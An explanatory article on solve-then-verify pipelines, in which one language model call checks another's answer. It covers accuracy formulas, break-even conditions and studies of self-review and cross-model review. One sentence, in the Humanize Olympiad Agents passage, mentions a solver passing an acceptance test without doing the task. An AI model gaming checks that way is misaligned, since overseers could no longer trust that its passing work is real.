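# Solve-then-verify pipelines: language models checking their own and each other's answers

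## What is a solve-then-verify pipeline?

In a solve-then-verify pipeline, one language model call (the solver) produces an answer and a second call (the verifier) checks it before anyone relies on it. Papers also call the solver a generator, writer or executor, and the verifier a reviewer or critic. The two calls may go to the same model or to different ones. Developers build these pipelines for mathematics, programming and scientific calculation, mostly because language models still make mistakes in fluent prose and nobody has time to read everything they write. The second call helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, which is not guaranteed.

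### One problem, from first answer to last

One example question is how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Only the square of a prime p has exactly three, namely 1, p and p². The largest prime whose square is below 1,000 is 31, since 31² is 961 and the next prime, 37, gives 1,369. There are eleven primes up to 31, so the answer is 11.

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, gave this question to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The model correctly set out to count primes, but it looked for primes "less than 31" instead of primes up to and including 31. Its list stopped at 29, and it answered 10. The researchers then gave the question and the whole solution to Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. They told it that the solution might be right or wrong, and that it should keep a right solution, correct a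 wrong one, and return a complete solution either way. Qwen3-8B worked out the correct bound, primes less than or equal to 31, but then copied the list that stops at 29, counted ten primes and returned 10.

When Qwen3-8B worked on this question alone, without seeing Llama's solution, it noted that 31² is 961, put 31 on the list and correctly answered 11. So the verifier was able to correct the mistake, but didn't when the solver's work was in its input. A verifier's tendency to follow the answer it is shown is called anchoring. Zhang and Shrestha chose this case to illustrate a pattern from a much larger comparison between review and the stronger model working alone, so the case by itself doesn't show how often anchoring happens.

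### What the check returns, and what happens next

Qwen3-8B returned a rewritten answer, but many verifiers return less, and the minimum is a verdict. In *SETS* (2025), a method in which a model checks and corrects its own attempts, the prompt for planning tasks has the model list every constraint in the task, test the proposed solution against each one, and end with a line that calls the solution correct or incorrect. A verdict can also be more detailed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical proofs, Pandit, Xu and colleagues had verifiers label each step of a proof or identify the first step that contains an error. A verdict has no effect unless a later stage of the pipeline acts on it.

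A verifier can instead write a criticism. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes three stages: a model gives an initial response, a model writes feedback on it, and a model refines the response using the feedback. For this to work, the criticism must be sound and the refining model must use it. Critique uptake is how often the criticism changes the answer. The survey contrasts this arrangement with direct refinement, in which a model gives a new answer without any written feedback, as happened with the review prompt in the prime-counting case.

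Some designs mix these forms. The verifier in *ODSA* (2026) receives a problem and a proposed final answer, but none of the working. It is instructed to assume the answer is wrong and look for the reason, for instance by substituting the answer back into the problem or searching for a counterexample. It returns only the word "VERIFIED" or a corrected answer, with no explanation. In the prime-counting case, such a verifier would have received the number 10 but not the truncated list.

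The verifier may also choose among several answers. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), the solver attempts each problem four times, and the researchers group attempts that reach the same answer. The verifier sees one solution for each distinct answer, without being told how many attempts reached it, and picks one. A verifier that only chooses cannot introduce a new wrong answer, but it can still choose a wrong answer over a right one, and it cannot correct a problem that all four attempts got wrong.

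When the verifier rejects an answer, the most common next step is to revise it. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, keeps a ledger of every step the solver records. A verifier works backward through the ledger from the proposed answer to the problem statement. If it rejects the answer, the system withholds the answer and sends back a list of required corrections. Another option is to sample again. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025) puts the failed solution and the feedback on it into a new prompt, generates several new solutions, and keeps the original in case the retry yields nothing. The rejected answer can also go to a person, which is common in software development.

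What happens after a rejection matters as much as the rejection itself. If the verifier rejects a correct answer and the case goes to a person, that person loses a few minutes. If the rejection triggers an automatic rewrite instead, the rewrite may make the answer wrong without anyone noticing.

### Who does the checking, and with what

A check is a self-review when the solver and verifier are the same model, and a cross-model review when they are different models. The prime-counting case is a cross-model review, while *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) uses self-review, since the model that wrote the solution also checks it. Self-review can take place in a new conversation, with its own instructions and only part of the earlier work, so what the verifier is given is a separate design choice from which model it is. When *Solver Agent* checks a single step, the verifier gets only that step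 and the earlier steps on which it depends. It also has its own computing tools, so it can derive a quantity again without relying on the calculation under review.

A verifier can check a solution by reading it and judging whether the argument holds, or by running code and reporting the result. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) uses both methods and keeps them strictly separate. It reserves the term "verifier" for the program and calls the language model that reads solutions the "reviewer". For mathematics, the program is Comparator. It builds the candidate proof in an isolated environment, confirms that the theorem is the one the solver was supposed to prove, and passes the proof to the kernel of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs line by line. For coding tasks, the agents write test cases and run the solution against them.

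A check of this kind would catch the prime-counting error. A few lines of code can count the numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors, and the result is 11 whatever the solver wrote, because the program doesn't use the solver's list. But a program tests only the problem as it was coded. If the solver had misread the problem as "at most three divisors" and written its test accordingly, the test would have confirmed the wrong number. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* therefore relies on the reading model to detect when the solver has misunderstood the problem or found a way to pass the acceptance test without doing the task.

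"Solve-then-verify" also has a narrower meaning that covers only the verifier's call, not the whole pipeline. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a prompt that makes the verifier solve the problem itself and then judge the proposed answer against its own solution.

### Why checking might be easier than solving

The case for the method rests on the fact that some tasks take far more work to solve than to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of a Sudoku, which may take many trials to fill in but almost no effort to check. Wei's other example is the code behind a large website, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Zhou and colleagues add factoring, where finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them back together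 is trivial. If the same is true for language models, a model should be able to catch mistakes that it could not avoid making. Kamoi and colleagues identify this as the hypothesis behind the simplest form of self-correction. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes it as an implicit assumption of the whole line of work, one that earlier research had found fragile when the verifier is imperfect.

A Sudoku is easy to check because its rules supply a test that doesn't depend on how the solver found the grid. The prime-counting question has no such test. To check the answer 10, a verifier must either count the primes again, which is most of the original problem, or look for missing primes in the solver's list. The advantage of checking over solving can be even smaller for a plain question of fact, since a model that checks a date of birth from memory does much the same thing as a model that recalls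 one. Even the website is only partly easy to check. Seeing that it loads is easy, but establishing that no unusual input will break it means thinking about all possible inputs.

When a model checks its own answer, it is more likely to catch a careless error than one caused by ignorance. If it went wrong because it lacks a fact or has learned a false one, it has the same gap when it checks the answer. But if it misread a bound the first time, it may well read it correctly the second time. Neither the solver nor the verifier is given a label showing which kind of error occurred.

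Pandit and colleagues tested the asymmetry on hard mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, leading models of 2025, wrote proofs for 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 of these proofs, and each model graded its own steps. On all but a few problems, a model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which made the researchers somewhat optimistic about verification.

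That comparison sets a low bar, though. A verifier that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps the solver got right, so its grading score would equal the solver's score. The share of wrong steps a model catches is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other two models' proofs. It may be worse at spotting its own mistakes, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so at least part of the reason seems to be that Gemini's errors were hard for anyone to spot.

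### The basic measures

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Both are needed to judge a verifier, because it could achieve perfect recall by rejecting everything or a false rejection rate of zero by accepting everything. Zhou et al. and Pandit et al. use different names for these measures because they count a correct answer as the "positive" case. Their true negative rate is recall, and their true positive rate is the share of right answers accepted, or 100% minus the false rejection rate. The average of these two rates is balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50%.

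These measures describe the verifier, and two more terms describe how revision changes the answers. Repair turns a wrong answer into a right one, and damage turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Think Again or Think Longer?* calls cases of damage "harmful flips" and warns that they can occur when a verifier writes another fluent solution without finding a specific error in the first.

For example, suppose a solver answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A verifier with 60% recall and a 10% false rejection rate rejects 18 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the 70 right ones. All 25 go back for revision. If the revision fixes 9 of the wrong answers but makes 3 of the right ones wrong, the pipeline ends with 76 right answers.

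The gain over the solver is the pipeline's final accuracy minus the accuracy of the solver alone. If the solver scores 70 alone and the pipeline scores 76, the gain is 6 points. But if the verifier is a different model that would have scored 80 by answering the questions itself, the gain over the stronger model is minus 4 points, and a single call to that model would have done better than the pipeline. The gain over the solver does not separate improvement that comes from checking from re-solving, which is improvement that arises because the verifier could have answered the question itself.

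### How common the practice is

AI review of AI-written code is already common in software development. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, VentureBeat, November 24). The survey reached 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 325 completed it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so has an interest in results that make review look like a pressing problem, such as the finding that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

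The 47% figure also doesn't separate agents that run on the same model that wrote the code from those that run on a different one, so it may combine self-review with cross-model review. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it becomes part of the product, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying flags can catch false rejections, but not errors that the tool misses. Only 22% said that their organizations track how many defects reach production.

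## When does a check raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

The pipeline with 100 questions gained six points because revision fixed nine answers and broke three. In any pipeline with one review and one revision, the change in accuracy is the share of all answers that revision fixes minus the share it breaks. We can therefore write the final accuracy as a formula and work out how good a check has to be before it helps.

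### The formula for final accuracy

Let a be the solver's accuracy, r the verifier's recall and f its false rejection rate. Let c be the chance that a rejected wrong answer comes back right, and d the chance that a rejected right answer comes back wrong.

A share 1 − a of the answers start out wrong. The verifier rejects a fraction r of them and the revision repairs a fraction c of those, which adds (1 − a)·r·c to the score. A share a start out right. The verifier rejects a fraction f of them and the revision damages a fraction d of those, which costs a·f·d. So

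final accuracy = a + (1 − a)·r·c − a·f·d

In the example, r was 0.6 and c was 0.5 (9 of 18), while f was 0.1 and d was 3 in 7. The formula gives 0.70 + 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.76.

This formula is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of answers on which someone has counted the rates. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula and checks it against data. The verifier is a program that compares the molecular formulas in a model's answer with a chemical database and gives the model the correct one where they differ. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were wrong on 22% of the molecular formulas they stated. The program caught 82% of these errors, and the models repaired 97% of the ones it caught. Leaving out damage, the equation predicts a remaining error rate of 4.5%, and the observed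 rate was 4%.

The rate at which revision breaks correct answers depends on the particular models, prompts and tasks, so it doesn't carry over from one pipeline to another. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When the model also received a piece of supporting material written by another model, it broke 100 of the same programs, with the same core instruction and tests. Someone who changes the prompt therefore has to measure the rate again.

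### Why the condition tightens as solvers improve

A check raises accuracy when repairs outnumber damaged answers, that is, when (1 − a)·r·c is larger than a·f·d. Dividing by 1 − a gives the break-even condition:

r·c > f·d × a/(1 − a)

The last factor is the number of right answers for every wrong one. As the solver improves, the verifier has fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil. Suppose that the check repairs 30% of all wrong answers, so that r·c is 0.3. The share of right answers that it can afford to damage then falls quickly:

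| Solver accuracy (a) | Right answers per wrong answer | f·d must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.300 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.033 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.003 |

Reitich points out that when 95% of the initial answers are right, a check that turns more than one in 19 of those right answers wrong will lower accuracy, even if it corrects all of the remaining 5%.

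Two results in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) show the effect of initial accuracy almost in isolation. Zhang had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then revise their answers with no outside information. On grade-school word problems (the benchmark GSM8K), Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right ones to wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones. Yet revision raised the 8B model's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points and lowered the 70B model's by 1.1. The 70B model started with 89% of its answers right, so it spoiled 159 answers and corrected only 122. The 8B model started with only 17% right, or 230 answers, and corrected 381, so its accuracy would have risen even if it had spoiled every right answer.

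Most published evaluations give only the accuracy before and after a check, which hides how often the check corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K to 183 after reviewing its own work. Reitich shows that, given these totals, GPT-4 could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, and spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones.

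Even a count of repairs can be inflated, because an automatic grader marks a correct answer wrong if it can't find it in the model's text. If the revised text states the same answer in a readable form, the grader records a repair although the model corrected nothing. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated such cases from real changes of answer in small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families and in two much larger ones, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Wherever at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability tended to move the score more than changes in the answers did. With the two large models, revision raised accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but among answers that were readable both times the net gain was zero in all five tests, though that part of the study was small. The same problem may affect the Llama-3.1-8B result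 above, since 17% is a strangely low first score on grade-school problems.

### A worked case with 100 olympiad problems

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the outcome of every rejection. The solver, an inexpensive Google model called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers once each and got 52 right. Three verifiers then reviewed the same 100 solutions: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. Each verifier either accepted a solution or rejected it with a written criticism, and the solver revised once after each rejection.

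| Verifier | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Damaged | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (self-review) | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review had by far the highest recall, 0.85 against 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b, but it raised accuracy only half as much as gpt-oss-20b did. Its c was 9 in 41, or 0.22, compared with 12 in 27, or 0.44, for gpt-oss-20b. The weak verifier approved nearly everything, and in one case praised a solution that gave 6 when the correct answer was 133. Adding this verifier roughly doubled the number of tokens used and changed no final answer.

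Self-review was also riskier than it looks. It rejected more than a third of the correct answers, 18 in all, but only three of these rejections did harm, because the solver returned the same answer in the other 15 cases. In one of the three, the verifier rejected a correct count of 17 circles, citing the irrelevant nine-point circle, and the solver changed its answer to 7. If the solver had switched to a wrong answer after all 18 rejections, as it did after these three, accuracy would have fallen to 43%.

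Overall, this self-review corrected 19% of wrong answers and made 6% of right ones wrong. At those rates, it would lower accuracy for any solver that is already right more than about 76% of the time. For a solver at 95%, it would lower accuracy by more than four percentage points. The rates would change on easier problems, so this is an illustration of the condition, not a forecast.

The study is a small pilot with one solver, one benchmark and one round of revision. The verifiers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, because longer inputs ran into a provider's rate limit. Even with this limit, 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b were unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances, so its true recall may be higher than 0.56. The 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the 6-point gain from self-review is not (p = 0.146), and neither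 is the difference in final accuracy between the two (p = 0.238). The study does show that the two verifiers reject very different answers, but not whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it is a different model or because it is a stronger one. Since no condition had gpt-oss-20b solve the problems alone, the study also can't rule out that some of its repairs came from solving the problem again.

### When the pipeline withholds rejected answers

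Everything so far assumes that a rejection leads to a revision. A pipeline can instead keep back what the verifier rejects, or pass it to a person, and then the number that matters is the accuracy of the answers it accepts. The verifier accepts a share a·(1 − f) of all answers correctly and a share (1 − a)·(1 − r) by mistake, so

accuracy of accepted answers = a·(1 − f) / [a·(1 − f) + (1 − a)·(1 − r)]

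The chances of repair and damage no longer matter here, and recall matters much more. Tanveer doesn't report the share of accepted answers that were right, but it can be worked out from the counts by subtraction. Self-review accepted 34 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 83% of the answers it accepted were right. The other model accepted 51 right and 21 wrong, or 71% right. Self-review was therefore better at deciding which answers to let through, although it was worse at improving them.

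Using gpt-oss-20b as the verifier releases 17 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones than self-review does. Self-review, the stricter verifier, is therefore the better filter if a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers to medical or financial questions easily do that much harm, but wrong answers in brainstorming probably don't.

The reversal is also less certain than it looks, because the 72 acceptances include the 16 unreadable reviews, which a sensible pipeline would not treat as approvals. If all 16 of those answers were wrong, gpt-oss-20b was right on 51 of the remaining 56, or 91%, and leads on both measures. If all 16 were right, its share of correct answers among the 56 drops to 63%.

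*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for resampling, in which the pipeline draws a new solution after each rejection. For a single problem, the chance of ending with a right answer is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution, multiplied by the accuracy of accepted answers on that problem. More attempts push the first factor toward 1 and leave the second unchanged. Resampling therefore has a ceiling of the form given above, but with the solver's chance of success on that problem in place of its average accuracy, so 83% is not the score the pipeline would reach by resampling until the verifier accepted a solution.

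Two extreme cases show how much this matters. If the solver has a 52% chance of solving each problem, resampling with the self-review rates raises accuracy to 83%. If it instead always solves 52 of 100 problems and never solves the other 48, accuracy stays at 52%. The verifier accepts each wrong answer with a probability of about 15%, so after enough attempts it has accepted one for every problem the solver can't solve. Tanveer's solver answered each problem only once, so we can't tell from the counts which case is closer to the truth.

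Other data suggest that real problems lie well toward the second extreme. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this effect in programming, using models of that year and unit tests as the verifier. Hard problems need more attempts, and a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem than on an easy one. When the paper included a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. For weak models and large penalties, the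 best number was sometimes zero.

### Finding an error without fixing it

If the pipeline does revise, recall helps little unless c is reasonably high. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured how often a changed answer was right. It tested five models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In some runs a model reviewed its own answer, and in others three copies of it debated for five rounds. When an answer changed, the new one was wrong between 53% of the time (Gemini in debate on the science questions) and 94% of the time (Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K).

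These numbers are less bad than they sound, because "detection" here means only that the answer changed, whatever the reason, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. In Tanveer's study, the solver changed 24 answers after criticism from gpt-oss-20b. Half of the new answers were wrong, but all of those had been wrong before, and the pipeline gained 12 points. A check with a c of 0.2 still helps if it leaves right answers unchanged, so the formula doesn't support Nilayam and colleagues' argument that adding agents or rounds can't improve expected accuracy while most changes come out wrong.

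Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of changes turned a right answer wrong, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to the science questions, it changed about 22% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. Those corrections should have raised accuracy by some 7 points, but it fell by 2, from 66.5% to 64.5%. Changes from right to wrong must then have lowered accuracy by around 9 points, which would make them over 40% of all changes. Unreadable answers, which are left out of the count of changes, may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Polat and colleagues directly observed right answers becoming wrong. When their models, working without a database, criticized their own figures for the formation energy of materials, they corrected 35 answers and spoiled 55.

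How often a model repairs a rejected answer depends heavily on what information the verifier returns. When the database program supplied the true value, models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors it flagged. Polat and colleagues then added a second detector, which flagged an answer if the model's repeated attempts disagreed. On formation energies, this raised recall from 19% to about 94% but did not improve accuracy. The detector flagged nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's right answers along with the wrong ones, and it could not supply the true value, so only 46% of the regenerated answers were right.

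In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), the researchers removed the problem of detection altogether. They told five models whether each of their answers to four-choice questions was wrong, without giving the right one. All five did better than with unaided self-reflection, but the improvement ranged from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. A model that merely dropped its first choice and guessed among the other three would repair a third of its errors. Knowing that an answer is wrong is evidently not the same as being able to replace it. (Why models reject so many of their own right answers in the first place is a subject for the next section.)

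### When the solver doesn't act on criticism

The chance of repair also depends on critique uptake, because a rejected answer becomes right only if the solver changes it and the new answer is correct. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured these two conditions separately on 4,181 olympiad-level problems. They compared two ways of organizing several copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the first, a planner breaks up the problem, an executor solves it, and a reviewer approves the answer or sends it back with advice. In the second, three equal peers discuss a shared answer and submit it only when all three approve.

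The dedicated reviewer was more precise, with 86% of its warnings pointing to a real error, compared with 64% in the peer discussion. But the pipeline with the reviewer had lower final accuracy, at 85.2% compared with 89.2%. After a useful criticism, the next answer changed only 33.6% of the time with the reviewer, compared with 93.5% among the peers. Useful criticism led to a repair in 5% of cases with the reviewer and 29% among the peers.

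But low uptake also protects right answers from bad advice. When the reviewer wrongly objected, the executor kept its right answer 92% of the time, while the peers did so 71% of the time. In the formula, low uptake reduces both c and d. Whether this helps accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong before the check. Many were wrong on these problems, of which gpt-oss-120b solves 57% in a single attempt.

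Uptake is a plausible but unproven explanation for the gap. The two designs also differ in who sees the current answer, who has to approve it, and how much text they generate (the peers generated about 50% more). Both could retry after a grader told them that a submission was wrong, although the peers already led on first submissions, 78.6% to 72.8%. Yang and colleagues tried to raise uptake by requiring the executor to acknowledge each criticism. The executor did so but changed its answer even less often, 17.5% of the time, and accuracy fell to 82.5%. Placing the criticism in the executor's working context instead raised accuracy to 86.3%. But uptake was 22.7%, still lower than in the original pipeline, so something besides uptake must have helped. In a smaller repetition with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reviewer was again more precise and the solver again acted on its advice less often, but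 the ranking of the designs changed.

Tanveer's solver was surprisingly good at acting on good criticism and ignoring bad criticism. Under self-review, the verifier rejected 41 wrong answers and 18 right ones, and the solver changed 32 of the wrong answers but only 3 of the right ones. The same model filled both roles, so it seems to have judged its own objections better as the solver than as the verifier.

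### Deciding when to revise

If a check helps on answers that are probably wrong and hurts on answers that are probably right, an obvious remedy is to revise only those that are probably wrong. Revision raises expected accuracy when the chance that an answer is wrong exceeds the break-even threshold D/(R + D), where R is the share of wrong answers that the procedure repairs (r·c) and D is the share of right answers that it damages (f·d). For the self-review in Tanveer's study, that threshold is about 24%.

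Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, built a system around this rule for questions about company reports, where a typical error is to give the right number for the wrong year. They score an answer by the individual facts it must state, so R and D refer to facts, and the threshold refers to the share of facts that are missing or wrong. To measure R and D, the system first revises draft answers to a large set of practice questions whose correct answers are known. For a new question, the model drafts an answer and then inspects it for five kinds of error without changing anything. A simple statistical model uses the result to estimate how much of the draft is wrong. The system keeps the draft if this estimate is below the threshold. If it is above, the system selects a specific check, points the model to the relevant passage or calculation, and allows it only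 to add a missing fact or replace a faulty one.

On FinQA, one of the three benchmarks, using the repair procedure without restriction damaged 8.1% of what was right and repaired 6.8% of what was wrong, so more than 54% of a draft had to be wrong for editing to repair more than it damaged. Across all three benchmarks, the full system repaired 14.6% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones, while a plain instruction to check and revise repaired 8.1% and damaged 6.7%. With three open-weight models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, the system beat the unrevised draft in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.7 to 5.9 points.

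Only part of that gain comes from deciding when to edit. The threshold raised the share of correct facts by 0.8 to 1.5 points compared with always repairing. The limits on what the model may change seem to matter more. For Qwen3-14B on the benchmark FinRank, the full system scored 35.6%. It scored 30.4% if it always repaired, 28.9% without the pointer to the evidence, and 27.4% if it could rewrite freely. The untouched draft scored 31.1%, higher than all three. FinRank has only 135 test questions, so each of these differences reflects a small number of answers, but the three changes ranked in the same order when the test was repeated on FinQA with a different model. The system also needs hundreds or thousands of practice questions with known answers, and it uses 56% more tokens than a plain review.

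Zhang tested the decision whether to revise on its own, across 82 combinations of model and task. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. Zhang then trained a small classifier to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the classifier added only 0.6 points to the 43.0% reached by revising everything. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and correlation, revision raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but the classifier prevented the entire gain.

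A selective rule should therefore be compared with both always revising and never revising, since a comparison with only one can make it look better than it is. When Zhang chose among the three policies for each combination, the chosen policy still scored below the unrevised answers in 10 of the 82 combinations. These results are also exploratory, because Zhang couldn't confirm for every combination that the classifier had been tested on questions it hadn't been trained on.

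Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic about selection by confidence, at least for models of up to 12 billion parameters. After removing the effect of unreadable answers, they found that the smallest models changed many answers but had no reliable signal of which ones to change. The larger models had better signals but almost never changed a readable answer, so there was almost nothing to select from. Selection gave a marginal benefit for only one combination of model and task, and that gain was negligible on new questions.

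## How well do models find errors in their own answers?

Self-review is the easiest check to set up, because it needs no second model. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether it works. In some studies, models approve almost everything they wrote, and in others they reject a large share of their own correct answers.

### The dispute of 2022 to 2024

*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reported some of the first gains from self-verification, using a method that checks mathematical answers by working backward. Suppose Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. The model solves the problem several times and produces two candidate answers, 2 and 18. It rewrites each as a statement, such as "Jackie has 2 more apples than Adam". The method then hides one of the original numbers, such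 as Jackie's 10, and asks the model to work it out. The candidate 2 gives 10, which matches the problem, while 18 gives 26, which doesn't. The method chooses the candidate that recovers the original numbers most often.

A backward check raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 era, from 60.8% to 65.1% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. The weaker code-davinci-001 gained less than a point on seven of eight benchmarks. The check helped code-davinci-002 much less when added to self-consistency, a method that samples many answers to each question and picks the most common one. Self-consistency alone scored 78.0%, and adding the backward check raised that to 78.3%.

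Madaan and colleagues (2023) reported much larger gains in *Self-Refine*, where one model writes an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it, repeatedly if necessary. Across seven tasks, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved by about 20 percentage points on average. Most of this improvement came from tasks such as writing dialogue, where a draft can be improved even if it contains no errors. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics reported no errors in 94% of cases.

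Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that revision without outside information makes reasoning worse. In their tests, GPT-4's correct answers on GSM8K fell from 191 to 183 after one round of review and to 178 after a second. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

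Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had found gains. Some of those studies had used the known right answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Under this setup, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. In the formula for final accuracy, this amounts to setting the false rejection rate to zero, which no real pipeline can do. Other gains came from a poor first prompt. One *Self-Refine* task was to write text that uses every word on a list, but the first prompt didn't make clear that every word had to appear. When Huang and colleagues stated this requirement in the first prompt, the first drafts scored higher than the refined ones had, and revising them lowered the score.

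*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (Tyen et al., 2024) tests finding errors separately from correcting them. The researchers collected step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and people marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best model tested, found the marked step, or correctly reported that there was none, only about 53% of the time. When the researchers supplied the location and had a model redo the solution from that step, many wrong answers became right.

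GPT-4 was checking PaLM 2's solutions there, not its own. Its trouble finding errors was therefore a general weakness at checking, and the result doesn't show that models are especially bad at finding their own mistakes. Learning where an error is also gives a model much more information than learning only that the answer is wrong, because it then knows which earlier steps it can trust and doesn't have to search the whole solution.

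### Self-review that changes almost nothing

Zhang and Shrestha more recently got a result that looks quite different from the losses Huang and colleagues saw. As a control for their comparison of models that review each other, they had each model review one of its own solutions, to test whether a second pass by itself makes a model drop right answers. The model received the solution in a new call, with the same instructions as in the prime-counting case, and was not told who had written it.

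When models reviewed their own correct solutions to questions that a second model had missed, they usually kept the right answer, doing so in 467 of 468 cases in math and 449 of 493 on knowledge questions. When they reviewed the second model's wrong answers to the same questions, they ended with the right answer in only 306 of the math cases and 218 of the knowledge cases.

Self-review also helped very little. In three of four 500-question tests, it changed the number of right answers by two, and in the fourth by five. In a separate run on 1,000 math questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's number of right answers from 783 to 788.

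Qwen3-8B had correctly answered 254 questions that Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, missed, and it kept 253 of those answers in this run. If it spoiled its other right answers at about the same rate, it lost around three in all. Since it ended with five more right answers than it started with, it would then have fixed roughly eight of its 217 wrong answers, or 4%.

Such a low figure could have several causes. The model may lack the knowledge needed to see the error, or it may favor text that it wrote itself. The reasoning it is checking may also steer it toward the same conclusion, whoever wrote that reasoning. A model that lacks knowledge needs a tool or a better-informed verifier, but if the solver's reasoning is misleading the check, hiding that reasoning could be enough.

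### Missing knowledge and shared errors

A model that can't solve a problem often can't tell that its answer is wrong. We can test this without self-preference using Zhang and Shrestha's counts for cross-model review, where every verifier read another model's work. On math questions that neither model could solve alone, review by the stronger model of a pair produced a right answer 10% of the time, and review by the weaker one 3%. When the solver was wrong but the stronger model could solve the question alone, review produced the right answer 47% of the time.

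So verifiers rarely correct a wrong answer to a question they couldn't have answered themselves, even when another model made the mistake. The estimated 4% for Qwen3-8B on its own errors is in the same range. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the failure of self-review comes from models being unable to answer the question.

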